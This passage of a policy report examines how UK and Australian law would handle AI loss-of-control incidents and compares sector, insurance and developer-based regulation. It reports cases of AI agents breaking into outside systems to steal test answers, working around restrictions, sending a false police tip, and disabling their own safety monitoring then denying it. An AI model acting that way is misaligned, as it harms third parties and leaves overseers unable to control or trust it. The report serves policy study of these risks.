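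Cybersecurity law has the same limitation. Under the 2024 law summarised in the Parliament of Australia's *Bills Digest No. 28, 2024-25*, businesses must report a ransom payment within 72 hours, and a review board can examine some incidents afterwards. Owners of critical infrastructure must also report attacks on it. These reporting duties fall on the victim, which makes sense when the attacker is a criminal who will not confess. In the Medicare incident, the agent belonged to a well-known company that had detailed records of the agent's actions but no duty to hand them over.

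Britain would probably have done no better if the portal had belonged to the National Health Service. The Computer Misuse Act 1990 also requires intent and knowledge, and without personal data the ICO would have had little to investigate. Britain's advantage is AISI's relationship with the developers, because an engineer who already works with AISI might phone it instead of emailing a public inbox. But Australia had an AI Safety Institute too, and it was among the bodies that took nine days to find out.

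### The other incidents

Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, announced on 16 July that an AI agent had breached some of its systems. It did not know which model was responsible. Five days later, OpenAI admitted that the agent was its own, according to *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* (Willison, 2026). OpenAI had been giving an unreleased model a cybersecurity test with its safeguards switched off. The agent escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face to steal the test's answers.

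In *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor at the University of Surrey, denied that the agent had gone rogue. "It was asked to do something, and it did it," he said, adding that it had basically cheated. He is right that the agent did not adopt its own goal, but the incident still counts as misalignment because OpenAI had not asked it to attack another company.

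On 9 October, Anthropic reported similar problems in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some belonging to American government agencies. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. Anthropic called the impact minimal.

In one incident in July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website, where it was marked as spam. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". A more plausible tip could have led detectives to pursue an innocent person, and they might have acted on it before learning where it came from.

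On 20 October, OpenAI described two recent cases in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied doing so. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that the company thought this might be "benign" over-persistence but had no satisfying explanation.

The table sets out the law for each incident. The last column lists powers that an authority could have tried to use.

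| Incident | Who noticed | Delay before disclosure | Closest law | What an authority could compel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare portal | OpenAI | 83 days | Australian computer offences | Records, in a criminal investigation with American help |
| Hugging Face | Hugging Face | 5 days between its announcement and OpenAI's | American computer fraud law | Records, in a criminal investigation |
| False police tip | Anthropic | About two months | Pennsylvania's law on false reports | Records, in a criminal investigation |
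| Weakened monitoring | OpenAI | Not public | Nothing close | Answers to questions, if the Federal Trade Commission asked |

The laws relevant to the first three incidents each require a person who acted intentionally or knew that something was false. The fourth incident had no outside victim because the agents were on OpenAI's own systems, so no website owner could complain and no hospital or bank had anything to report to its regulator. Existing law covered this incident least, even though it was the most like the active route to losing control, in that the agents interfered with the people who were supposed to supervise them.

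### What depended on the companies

If OpenAI had never reviewed its old runs, Services Australia might never have learned of the intrusion, which it had not noticed in 83 days. Outsiders do find some incidents. The researchers in Nolan's article found undisclosed attacks on Australian government sites, an American data site and the University of New Mexico. But outsiders have to work from the traces an agent leaves in public, while the developer has its own logs.

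OpenAI appears to have had no duty under Australian law to report the breach, and keeping quiet could have spared it a public rebuke from a prime minister and an inquiry into possible criminal charges. Voluntary disclosure works badly if the companies that disclose the most get most of the blame. OpenAI still had reasons to come forward, because outsiders might have exposed the breach and it would have lost far more trust for hiding it. Those reasons are stronger for a famous company that wants government contracts than for a small developer that gets little scrutiny.

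Hugging Face found the intruding agent without OpenAI's help but could not tell whose it was. If OpenAI had stayed silent, the American police might have traced the agent eventually. Until then, nobody outside OpenAI could have asked the company to check whether the same model was attacking anyone else.

The companies also decided for themselves what to do about their agents. OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), which OpenAI published in November, describes the changes it made:

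- frontier training now runs without live internet access
- OpenAI's strongest models continually test the containment
- a central system can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt
- OpenAI must make an evidence-based argument for safety, and review it, before staff can use a research model.

Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

These are serious measures, and a regulator with full powers might not have acted as fast. Stopping frontier training for 11 days sets a company back against its competitors, and it is not clear that any of the British regulators could have ordered it.

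But OpenAI chose when the pause began, which models it covered and when it ended. If OpenAI had carried on training, the Australian government could only have objected. No government could have extended the 11-day pause or inspected the new controls before training resumed. A rival with the same problem was free to ignore it. The companies could also reverse their new rules on internet access, and they will have a reason to, because agents that work offline learn less about the real internet and are harder to test realistically.

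### Did the law work?

There is a reasonable case that existing law handled the incidents adequately. They did little damage, and Albanese called the direct implications of the Medicare breach "minor". The companies told the victims and then the public. By 16 October, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). Computer misuse and privacy law covered attacks on other people's systems, at least on paper, and could have led to prosecutions or lawsuits if somebody had acted deliberately or stolen personal records. Punishing a company for an accident that hurt nobody, when it has apologised and changed its practices, might do little except discourage future disclosures.

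It is a fair account of the outcome, but a less convincing defence of the arrangements that produced it, because so much depended on the companies. In the two incidents with the clearest dates, disclosure was fast after the victim had already gone public and slow when only OpenAI knew. Two cases are too few to establish a pattern, but they are consistent with outside pressure speeding up disclosure.

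Critics of the existing law can point to when the authorities learned of the incidents and what they could then do. Australia's computer offences apply abroad but require intent. The government had no right to be told about the breach and no way to halt the training that led to it. Its AI Safety Institute had some expertise but could not help until somebody told it about the breach. These arrangements clearly fail the test of adequacy at the training stage, where the breach happened, and do only a little better after the incident. The European Commission has since used rules that neither Britain nor Australia has to question OpenAI and Anthropic about how they contain their models.

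More legal powers would not have fixed every problem. A compulsory report could also have sat in the wrong inbox for 36 hours, and better law would not have helped Services Australia's staff recognise an unfamiliar kind of incident. The government was at fault for nine days of the delay, less than a tenth of the total.

### What small incidents reveal about catastrophic risk

In 2005 an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people. Injury rates had been improving, and a later inquiry found that BP had wrongly taken this as a sign that its plants were safe. Slips and falls have different causes from explosions, so a lower injury rate was not evidence that an explosion was less likely. Small AI incidents are evidence about the risk of a catastrophic loss of control only to the extent that the two would share causes.

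The agents in the Medicare and Hugging Face incidents got past real barriers without anyone telling them to, and both found a way to reach other people's computers. Agents also interfered with oversight by weakening OpenAI's monitoring. None of this was certain a few years ago, when most of the evidence came from artificial experiments.

As far as the public accounts show, the agents broke rules to finish tasks people had given them, as in Christiano's example, and none tried to escape human control for its own sake. OpenAI found no sign that the Medicare agent tried to keep its access, and nothing suggests that it resisted shutdown or copied itself elsewhere. The incidents also provide no evidence about how much harm an escaped system would do.

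If OpenAI's review covered two billion runs and the 19 published cases were the only failures, about one run in 100 million went wrong. The true rate is probably higher, because outside researchers found cases that OpenAI had not disclosed and many of the runs may have had no chance to affect anyone. Even an accurate rate would apply only to the models of mid-2026 and the tasks they were doing.

Sceptics and pessimists could both have predicted incidents like these, so neither side should change its estimate of the probability of catastrophe very much. The incidents are a bigger challenge to Narayanan and Kapoor's example of the paperclip robot, whose owner would catch the problem early. OpenAI's agent took data it had no right to while researching medical spending, and OpenAI apparently didn't record the problem until 54 days later. But OpenAI then redesigned its controls, as Narayanan and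 Kapoor would expect, and the delay did no serious harm.

Willison concluded from the Hugging Face breach that unequal access to the best models is making it harder for people to secure their software. Better defences would have helped in both break-ins.

The delays are probably the most useful evidence for a government. Emergency plans like those in the RAND study depend on an early warning from the developer, but in the Medicare case the developer took up to 54 days to notice the intrusion, and the prime minister's office did not hear about it for 92 days. Hugging Face did catch its intruder, and a system spreading across the internet would probably attract attention sooner than one brief intrusion into a statistics portal, though it might not if it were trying to avoid attention.

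## Whether extending existing law would close the gaps

Parliament could keep sector-based regulation and widen the powers it provides. In October 2026 the British government began doing this through the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was already before Parliament. On 12 October the AI minister announced in *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (Narayan, 2026) that ministers were considering how the bill could better protect against "loss of control risks". A week later the government tabled a new clause.

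### How the October clause would work

The bill updates 2018 regulations on the security of the computer systems behind essential services such as energy, health and drinking water. Power companies and hospital trusts already have to protect those systems and report serious incidents to their regulators. The bill extends these duties to more kinds of company, including operators of large data centres, and requires a first report within 24 hours.

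Regulators would also be able to designate a company as a "critical supplier" if it relies on computer systems and an incident affecting those systems could disrupt an essential service badly enough to harm the economy or daily life. Travers Smith's *The UK's new Cyber Security and Resilience Bill* reports that the government's examples are companies that supply diagnostics to the NHS or chemicals to water companies. How the bill applied to AI developers was less clear. Baroness Kidron tabled an amendment, included in UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026), to find out whether the bill's definition of a digital service covered large language models and chatbots.

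The October clause would bring developers in as suppliers. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, describes how:

1. An energy company or data centre uses a developer's model, or builds something on a model whose weights anyone can download.
2. The model and its developer could then both fall within the bill as a critical supplier, wherever the developer is based.
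3. The government could inspect the company, test its platform, or require it to test its models.
4. If the company did not comply, ministers could impose sanctions.

Smith thinks the clause gives ministers too much discretion. The government's stated purpose is narrower. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports that the amendment should help officials understand how AI cyber incidents happen and prevent more of them. The government would then consult industry and introduce secondary legislation. Ministers make such rules under an Act, and Parliament can usually accept or reject them but not amend them. A developer therefore could not tell from the clause alone which models it would have to test, or for what.

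The clause was proposed after the Commons had already passed the bill. Peers were due to debate it on 26 October, at the last stage where the Lords normally make substantial changes. When a bill goes back to the Commons, MPs often have only a few hours to consider all the Lords' amendments. Smith objects that a power of this size deserved more scrutiny, and she has a point, whether or not the power itself is a good idea.

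### Whether it applies early enough

Officials could designate a developer before any disaster, because designation depends on what an incident could disrupt. But a provider of an essential service, such as a hospital, must already rely on the developer, and a company whose only model is still in training has no such customer.

Most frontier developers do have products in use, but it is less clear whether officials who designated a developer because of a released model could then examine an unreleased one. One can reasonably argue that they could. If a hospital depends on a developer's servers, an internal agent that could break into those servers endangers the hospital, so containing the agent is part of keeping the service secure. OpenAI's agents had weakened the company's monitoring, so this danger is plausible.

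A developer could weaken this argument by keeping its research computers separate from the ones that serve customers, which is good practice anyway. The argument fails if the agent attacks someone else's website but not the developer's own service, as happened with Medicare.

The bill also treats large data centres as essential services, including those that serve only their owner if they are big enough. A developer that trained models at its own large site in Britain would have security duties there before it released anything. But those duties concern the site's computer systems, and a training run can produce a badly misaligned model without any security fault. Most frontier training also happens outside Britain.

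If OpenAI's agent had broken into an NHS portal, the NHS body would have had to report the incident soon after learning of it. But it might have taken months to notice, as Services Australia noticed nothing for 83 days. OpenAI knew for the last 29 of those days. Any duty on OpenAI to tell someone in Britain would depend on whether the regulations for AI suppliers covered harm to systems other than their own.

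Ministers have said they will also look at near misses. Eight months earlier, in February, Ben Spencer, a Conservative shadow minister, had proposed an amendment on this, recorded in TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 15* (2026). Organisations would have had to state in incident reports whether an autonomous system had failed in a way new to the sector, even if somebody had prevented the harm. This would have produced useful warnings, but only from organisations that already had to report.

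The Labour MP Alex Sobel's amendment, *"Last-resort" powers in respect of data centres and AI models* (2026), went further on the power to stop AI by proposing emergency powers over both. But its definition of an emergency required that an AI system in a data centre had caused or contributed to the compromise of one or more computer systems. A minister who learned that a model was resisting shutdown might have had to wait if it had not yet compromised anything.

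### The other October measures

The government also announced a specialist capability to respond to major incidents involving AI agents. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) warns that such an incident could unfold faster and more widely than the incidents governments are used to. The National Cyber Security Centre and AISI are among the bodies working on the plans, which were "first steps" in October.

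A team like this could have saved Australia some of the nine days it took for news of the Medicare breach to reach the right officials, but none of the 83 days before OpenAI's email. It would also have no power over a developer that declined to help, unless the bill or another law gave it that power.

Other measures make it harder for an AI system to do damage. In two pilots, government teams used AI to find and address 1,352 vulnerabilities across 18 departments, and ministers are extending the programme. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend this kind of resilience.

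Pre-release testing remained voluntary. In August, eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026) reported that Narayan defended the voluntary system but would not rule out legislation. By October, he said AISI was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Keeping that access had taken weeks of work with the companies and the American government, including a gathering of developers at Dumfries House in Scotland. A country with a legal right of access might still need diplomacy, but it would negotiate from a stronger position.

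Narayan also told developers, "if you cannot adequately control the risks, do not release the system," but he had no general power to make them comply.

### The five questions and the ten gaps

The clause would give developers new duties to accept inspection and test their models, but no duty to keep those models under control. Officials would gain a real right to information from developers in scope. Their power to stop a developer would be weaker, because penalising it for refusing a test is not the same as ordering it to halt training. The bill separately lets ministers give directions to regulated companies to protect national security, which might partly fill that gap. The clause also applies to companies abroad, though it could be difficult to enforce against them.

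Some existing regulators would need outside expertise to enforce an extended law. A water regulator, for example, could not assess a frontier model by itself. In his speech *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026), the minister recalled that early laws protecting children in factories achieved little until 1833, when the government appointed inspectors. There were four inspectors for thousands of mills. Britain is better prepared now if the regulators who enforce the bill can call on AISI, which has more than 100 technical specialists.

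The table applies the bill, including the October clause, and the other October measures to the gaps that the Commons committee found.

| Gap | Effect | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Definitions of acceptable harm and risk thresholds | Open | Ministers could set some later in regulations |
| Statutory access to models | Narrowed | Officials could inspect and test, if the developer counts as a supplier |
| Independent verification of safety claims | Narrowed | Officials could check some claims themselves |
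| Controls on internal deployment, training and containment | Mostly open | Only arguable where an internal model threatens a service in use |
| Safety evidence before release | Open | A new model needs no approval |
| Compulsory incident reporting | Narrowed | Essential services report, but developers may not have to |
| Power to restrict or halt deployment | Narrowed | Directions are possible where national security is at stake |
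| Safeguards for irreversible release | Open | Nobody can recall published weights |
| Liability and redress | Open | The bill is about security, not compensation |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Open | Existing employment law still applies |

Extending existing law would not completely close any of the ten gaps. It would narrow four of them, mostly after release, when a service already depends on the model. This would be a worthwhile improvement for hospitals and power grids, and it would help with the passive route to losing control. It would do much less about a model that begins to evade oversight inside the company that built it.

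Timing is another weakness. Before the October clause appeared, the law firm Pinsent Masons wrote that the bill's implementation would stretch into 2029. If models keep improving at the rate METR measured, the length of task they can complete will grow more than a hundredfold by January 2029. The pace may well slow, and ministers could bring the AI powers into force early, but they would still be writing regulations for models quite unlike the ones that prompted the clause.

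### What happened when regulators got new powers over suppliers

The UK has already tried extending existing law in finance. Parliament created powers over critical third parties in 2023, and the regulators' rules took effect in January 2025. A year later, MLex's *UK govt, regulators 'not doing enough' on AI risks in finance* (2026) reported that the government had not yet used them.

The Treasury Committee wanted HM Treasury to designate the major AI and cloud providers as critical third parties by the end of 2026. Regulation Tomorrow's *House of Commons Treasury Committee report on AI in financial services* (2026) summarises its other demands, including practical guidance from the FCA on how existing rules apply to AI. The committee also found that neither the FCA nor the Bank of England ran AI-specific cyber or market stress tests.

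In its reply, the Treasury agreed that the risks needed managing, but pointed out that existing rules already require financial firms to manage technology risks. Regulation Tomorrow's *TSC publishes regulator responses to its report on AI in financial services* (2026) reports that the Treasury was still gathering evidence on designation.

Almost three years after Parliament acted, officials were still working out whom to regulate, in a sector with some of the country's best-resourced regulators. Some caution is reasonable, because designation imposes costs and a supplier might treat it as an official seal of approval. But a health or water regulator with the new power to designate AI suppliers may not be any quicker.

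If the Treasury designated a frontier developer, the regulators could examine how its services might fail and how banks would cope. Stress tests might show, for example, that several banks' agents would all sell the same assets within seconds. This work is valuable, but measures that help a bank survive a supplier's failure, such as having a second supplier, do nothing to control an AI system that has escaped from the first.

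### Liability and compulsory insurance

Parliament could make developers pay for the harm their models do and require them to insure against it, instead of telling them which precautions to take. Insurers would then have a financial reason to assess how risky each developer was. They could charge careful developers less and refuse to cover reckless ones. If the law banned uninsured training, a refusal would work much like a regulator's order to stop.

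Insurers have done this successfully before. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, founded in Connecticut in 1866, sent engineers to inspect the boilers it insured. Customers bought its policies as much for the inspections as for the cover. This worked because boilers exploded often enough for the company to learn the causes, an engineer could see a corroded plate, and one explosion did not set off many others. The company could also afford to pay for the damage.

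Frontier AI does not meet these conditions well. Insurers have few past claims to learn from. Their engineers would have to judge whether a model was misaligned, which METR could not do with confidence even after being given unusual access to Anthropic. Many losses could also occur at once, because thousands of customers use the same model and would be exposed to the same fault. In late 2025, some large insurers asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI claims from certain policies, which suggests they would rather avoid the risk than police it.

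The biggest problem with compulsory insurance is the size of a possible catastrophe. Suppose a developer has a 0.1% chance each year of causing a £10 trillion loss. The expected loss is £10 billion a year, but no insurer could cover the full loss, since all the world's reinsurers together have less than $1 trillion of capital. If the law required £1 billion of cover, the fair premium would be £1 million a year. A precaution that halved the risk would then be worth £5 billion a year to society but save the developer only £500,000 a year in premiums. The risk to its own assets would give the developer a further incentive, but only up to the value of those assets.

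Nuclear power has the same problem, and governments have solved it only in part. British law makes the operator of a nuclear site liable without proof of fault and requires it to have insurance or similar security, but caps its liability. The state covers claims above certain limits. Reactor safety depends mainly on licensing and inspection, with insurance as a supplement.

To get round the cap, the American law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed that courts award punitive damages for smaller incidents that could have been much worse. Developers would then pay for the risk they took as well as the damage they did. If an incident had a 1 in 10,000 chance of becoming a £10 trillion catastrophe, the extra damages would be £1 billion. This would give developers a reason to prevent near misses, but it might also give them a reason to hide any that happened. Courts would have to estimate the probability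 of catastrophe, which experts cannot agree on, and Parliament would have to change the law because English courts award punitive damages only in narrow circumstances.

Compulsory insurance could still help with ordinary failures and moderate cyber incidents, where losses are significant but insurers could still pay them. It would also generate claims data. But it would be a poor substitute for regulation of catastrophic risk, because insurers would have to price a loss they could not cover.

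### Regulatory debt

The American technology policy researchers Asad Ramzanali and Anna Lenhart argue that patching old laws builds up "regulatory debt". The phrase resembles "technical debt", programmers' name for the extra work a quick fix creates later. Adding one more exception to old code saves time at first, but everyone who works on the code afterwards has to understand the exception.

Britain's bill amends regulations based on a European directive on network security. An AI developer's duties under it depend on whether regulators can designate the developer as a supplier, as they might a company that sells water chemicals. Several regulators could designate the same supplier, so the bill requires them to coordinate, according to Travers Smith. A developer that sells to hospitals, power companies and banks might answer to a health regulator, an energy regulator and the financial regulators,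 under two separate regimes, without any of them having clear authority over its next model.

Extending existing law can still be worthwhile, despite the problems it leaves for later, because it can be much faster. Labour promised binding rules for the leading developers in 2024 and more than two years later had not published a bill. By contrast, ministers turned an announcement into a clause in one week because a suitable bill was already available. Incremental change also leaves in place what works. In a written answer in February, the minister favoured regulating most AI systems at the point of use (*Artificial Intelligence*, Narayan, 2026). Little of the evidence on loss of control contradicts that view, and the disagreement is about a handful of developers.

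Any regulation may also delay access to new models. Smith cites research from the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that companies delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain and 11% in the European Union, compared with the United States. Britain had no dedicated frontier rules, so the stricter European rules might explain at most the difference of four percentage points. A cautious British clause would presumably have a smaller effect.

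Amending existing law can still take years. The government announced in November 2022 that it would update the 2018 regulations, introduced the bill three years later and expected to finish implementing it in 2029. An amendment can also use up the political will for a better law, because ministers can tell their critics that they have already acted.

Parliament could guard against this by setting an expiry date for the AI powers, perhaps three years after the bill becomes law. Officials could use the powers and learn from them until then. Ministers would then have to propose something better or explain to Parliament why the powers were enough.

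## The case for regulating the developer instead of the use

Extending existing law would affect developers mainly through their customers. Parliament could instead give frontier developers duties that apply whatever people use their models for. Anderljung and colleagues made an early case for this in 2023. Several of them worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Microsoft. These companies would have had to obey such rules, but might also have benefited from any that burdened smaller rivals.

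The argument has three premises about frontier models and needs a fourth about developers:

1. A model can have dangerous abilities that nobody predicted or noticed in testing.
2. Once a model is in use, nobody can reliably prevent it from causing harm.
3. Its abilities spread quickly, including to criminals and hostile governments that no regulator can reach.
4. The developer knows more about the model than its customers do and has better means of changing it.

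If all four are true, a regulator that waits for a harmful use will often act too late, and often against the wrong company. Anderljung and colleagues thought sector rules were valuable but expected them to miss some of the most severe risks, so they wanted regulation to begin during development.

The fourth premise is the least controversial. Ritchie and colleagues point out that a developer can adjust a model's training data or teach it to refuse harmful requests, while the developer's customers can do neither.

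### How the 2023 premises have held up

In 2023, much of the evidence for unexpected abilities came from narrow tasks, such as unscrambling words, on which models improved suddenly as they grew. Researchers disputed whether these jumps were real or came from the scoring method. Progress on broader measures has since been fairly regular, as METR's doubling times suggest. But no trend line predicted that one of OpenAI's agents would break into Hugging Face. Anderljung and colleagues also worried that models might behave differently in testing and in use, and AISI has since evaluated a model that usually suspected it was being tested. The premise has held up, although the public incidents involved surprising behaviour more than surprising abilities.

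Released models are also hard to control. AISI showed this by getting past their safeguards, though that is mainly evidence about misuse. OpenAI had not released the models that broke into Medicare and Hugging Face, so the trouble started before release, earlier than the second premise suggests.

AI capabilities spread fast. In February 2023, Meta gave its LLaMA model to researchers who applied for it, and within a week people had posted it on several websites. By 2026, freely downloadable models were months behind the best ones. This weakens the case for regulating developers, because rules for a few leading companies achieve less if others can soon match them. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, replies that watching the leading companies gives the state a "preview" of what many more people will soon be able to do. A few months'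 warning might be enough to fix vulnerable software, but probably not to learn how to control a superintelligent system.

### Harm before there is a use

Sector regulators have little to act on while a developer uses a model only for its own research. Anderljung and colleagues noted in 2023 that internal use blurs the line between development and deployment, so they considered licences for both.

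*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) describes how harm could spread inside a company. A misaligned model might help build its successors, update existing models or monitor the company's security, so one fault could affect everything the company makes. This was mostly hypothetical until 2026, when AI began to lead a substantial share of Anthropic's research.

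Governments already regulate some dangerous things that nobody is selling. In the United States, an experimental aircraft needs a special certificate before it can fly. Laboratories that hold certain dangerous pathogens must register with the government, assess their security and accept inspections. An accident during research can hurt people outside the laboratory, and so can an AI agent with internet access. The comparison is weaker for a model on isolated computers, which is a reason to make a developer's duties depend on what its model can access.

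### Regulating the company instead of the model

Ball and Ramakrishnan would choose whom to regulate by looking at the company. Their sample law covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one, on research and development of broadly capable AI. They offer the figure as an illustration and leave the duties open, but describe a range:

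- telling the public or the government about training, safety tests and risky internal deployments, and about any dangerous abilities that have plausibly emerged
- writing and following a plan for managing new kinds of risk
- appointing a chief risk officer who reports to the board, and bringing in independent auditors for risky decisions
- at the strictest end, working under licences and constant inspection, as nuclear power stations do.

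Disclosure alone would meet only part of the adequacy test, because officials would learn about a dangerous model during training but would need a further power to stop it.

The usual alternative is a compute threshold. In September 2024, California's governor vetoed a bill that would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. That same month, OpenAI released o1, which improved largely through a new training method and more computation when answering. A smaller version, o1-mini, beat many larger models at mathematics and coding, though it was almost certainly below the bill's threshold. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) identifies the same weakness in European and American rules, which assumed that better models would come mainly from larger initial training runs.

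Even counting the computation used to train a model is difficult. A developer might use one model to write training data for another, or restart a failed training run from halfway through, and lawmakers would have to decide whether the extra computation counts. Basing regulation on whether a model has a dangerous ability would be worse, because a developer could avoid regulation by not looking for that ability.

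The table compares the two triggers.

| Case | Compute threshold | Company spending threshold |
|---|---|---|
| A rich company trains a very large model | Covered | Covered |
| The same company trains a small but very capable model | Probably missed | Covered |
| It guards a powerful training method badly, and a rival steals it | Missed | Covered |
| It runs hundreds of small models as a team | Probably missed | Covered |
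| A small company finds a cheap way to train a dangerous model | Missed | Missed |

The last row shows the main weakness of Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal, and they concede they have no very good answer to it. Ball expects the cost of any given capability to fall about tenfold in a year. At that rate, a capability that costs $1 billion today would cost $10 million in two years, far below the spending threshold. A law that covered companies meeting either threshold would catch some of these cases, but not the small company in the table.

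A company might also try to avoid regulation by dividing its spending among subsidiaries. Banking and employment law already deal with this tactic through tests of who controls the group, and it would be easy to spot among so few frontier developers.

### Supervising developers like banks

A threshold determines which developers the law covers, but the government must still decide how to monitor them. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare developers to banks, which can become unsafe overnight because of a decision by their managers. A medicine usually doesn't become more dangerous after it leaves the factory, so a regulator can approve it once and then check how the company makes it. But a frontier developer changes its models and their permissions all the time, so inspecting it only at each release would miss much of the risk.

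Large banks have supervisors who follow them continuously. In 2014, the US Federal Reserve assigned 15 to 20 people to each of the eight largest bank groups. Bank supervisors read frequent internal reports, question staff and can demand almost any document. They start by judging how well the bank manages its own risks, and look at the underlying data when something seems wrong. Peter Wills proposed similar supervision for frontier developers in a 2025 paper. Supervisors would have the power to delay or reverse a model's deployment.

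Supervision would suit a field with no settled safety tests, because supervisors can change their questions without waiting for a new rule. It would also be affordable. Assigning 20 supervisors to each of six developers would take 120 people, not many more than the technical specialists AISI already has, and the developers could pay for them through fees. In the Medicare case, a supervisor with access to OpenAI's security records could have learned of the breach about four weeks before OpenAI told Australia.

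But supervisors can see a problem and still fail to stop it. Silicon Valley Bank had 31 open warnings from its supervisors when it collapsed in March 2023, after depositors withdrew more than $40 billion in a day. The Federal Reserve's own review concluded that its staff had not pushed the bank hard enough to fix the problems. Supervisors of AI companies would also face a vast number of agent logs and rely on the companies to tell them which ones to read.

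### Objections to developer rules

**Computation thresholds go out of date.** Ritchie and colleagues calculate that the computation used to train the most capable models grew by a factor of 786 million between 2010 and May 2024, or roughly fourfold a year. If that growth continued, a threshold set at the level of the largest model would be a tenth of the new largest model's level in under two years, and would cover many models no longer at the frontier. They suggest a moving threshold, such as one covering any model within a factor of ten of the largest. The regulator would then have to publish the current figure, since developers do not know how much computation their rivals use. A spending threshold would need changing less often.

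Anderljung and colleagues warned that premature rules could entrench the wrong methods and even hamper safety research, and they would reserve licences for the highest-risk activities. But a government can collect information before it knows which precautions to require. *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) proposes a register of frontier models. Developers would tell the government, in confidence, how they trained a model, which tests they ran and what risks they knew of, but the model would not have to pass any test. Businesses could buy only registered models, so suspending a registration would quickly halt a model's use. However, the register is for models that a developer wants to deploy in the country, so it would need to be extended to cover those that stay inside the company.

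There is a serious risk that the companies will capture the regulator, particularly with close supervision, where much of the work is confidential and staff may hope for a job at the company they oversee. Anderljung and colleagues suggest rotating staff and making them wait before they join the industry. Ball doubts that a central government regulator could keep up, and prefers competing private bodies that the government would license and oversee. Developers that chose to meet a private body's standards would gain protection from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models.

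Private bodies might hire experts faster than a government could. But they would compete for developers' business, much as credit rating agencies competed for business from the banks whose mortgage securities they overrated before 2008. Ball's proposal includes safeguards against this, but a developer could still stay out of the scheme, so it does not pass the adequacy test. The risk of regulatory capture is also a weak argument for voluntary arrangements, because they already leave the final decision to the company. Large companies might still use regulation to keep out competitors, although a $1 billion threshold would exempt most start-ups.

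Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that regulating the use of AI can burden far more businesses than regulating its developers. Under a Texas bill that legislators considered until March 2025, a company that advertised a job on social media might have needed to write an impact assessment, because an algorithm affected who saw the advertisement. That bill was badly drafted and does not discredit every rule on use, and Britain's rules are much lighter. Supporters of existing law on applications as the default also say that it leaves developers free to experiment and targets actual harm. But developer rules would apply to perhaps five to ten American companies, and a customer can do little about deception that a model learned in training.

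### When a weak rule makes things worse

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, used game theory to study where rules should fall. Their model has a regulator, a developer of general-purpose AI and a specialist company that adapts it for one field, such as medicine. They act in this order:

1. The regulator announces a minimum level of safety for the developer, the specialist, both or neither.
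2. The two companies agree how to split the revenue.
3. The developer builds the technology to some level of safety.
4. The specialist can raise that level further.
5. The product earns revenue, and the companies share it.

Either company can walk away, in which case both get nothing.

In the simplest version, safety is a single number. If the developer reaches *b*₀ and the specialist raises it to *b*₁, the product earns *r* × *b*₁. The developer pays *c*₀ × *b*₀² and the specialist pays *c*₁ × (*b*₁ − *b*₀)². The table shows the results when *r*, *c*₀ and *c*₁ are all 1 and the companies split the revenue equally.

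| Minimum for developer | Minimum for specialist | Developer's level | Final safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| None | 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| 0.50 | None | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.13 | 0.31 |
| 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

When only the specialist has to meet a minimum of 0.40, the developer can spend nothing on safety and leave the specialist to comply. The developer earns more, and the product is less safe than it would be without any rule. In this example, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 backfires this way. A minimum below 0.375 changes nothing, and one above 0.5 improves safety unless it is so strict that a company walks away. Laufer and colleagues proved that whenever both companies get a share of the revenue, some weak minimum for the specialist will backfire.

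With suitable rules for both the developer and the specialist, safety doubles and each company's profit rises by a third. A mutual promise to try harder would not have achieved this, because once the developer had reached a safety level of 0.5, the specialist would have earned more by stopping at 0.75 than by continuing to 1. A binding rule lets each company rely on the other to do its part.

These results depend on assuming that customers pay more for safer products, that costs rise with the square of the effort, that everybody obeys the rules, and that the regulator can measure safety. Nobody can yet measure safety reliably for frontier AI.

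The game assumes that the specialist can make up for the developer's neglect, and this assumption matters even more for loss of control. A hospital can restrict an agent's permissions, but it cannot remove a tendency that arose in training. If specialists could do nothing about safety, the developer would have nobody to leave the work to, and a weak sector rule would no longer backfire. The game also leaves out internal deployment, since a model that no specialist adopts earns nothing and harms nobody. It is therefore better evidence about ordinary product failures than about loss of control, though it is a good reason not to assume that a weak sector rule is better than none.

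### What happened to Anthropic's promise to pause

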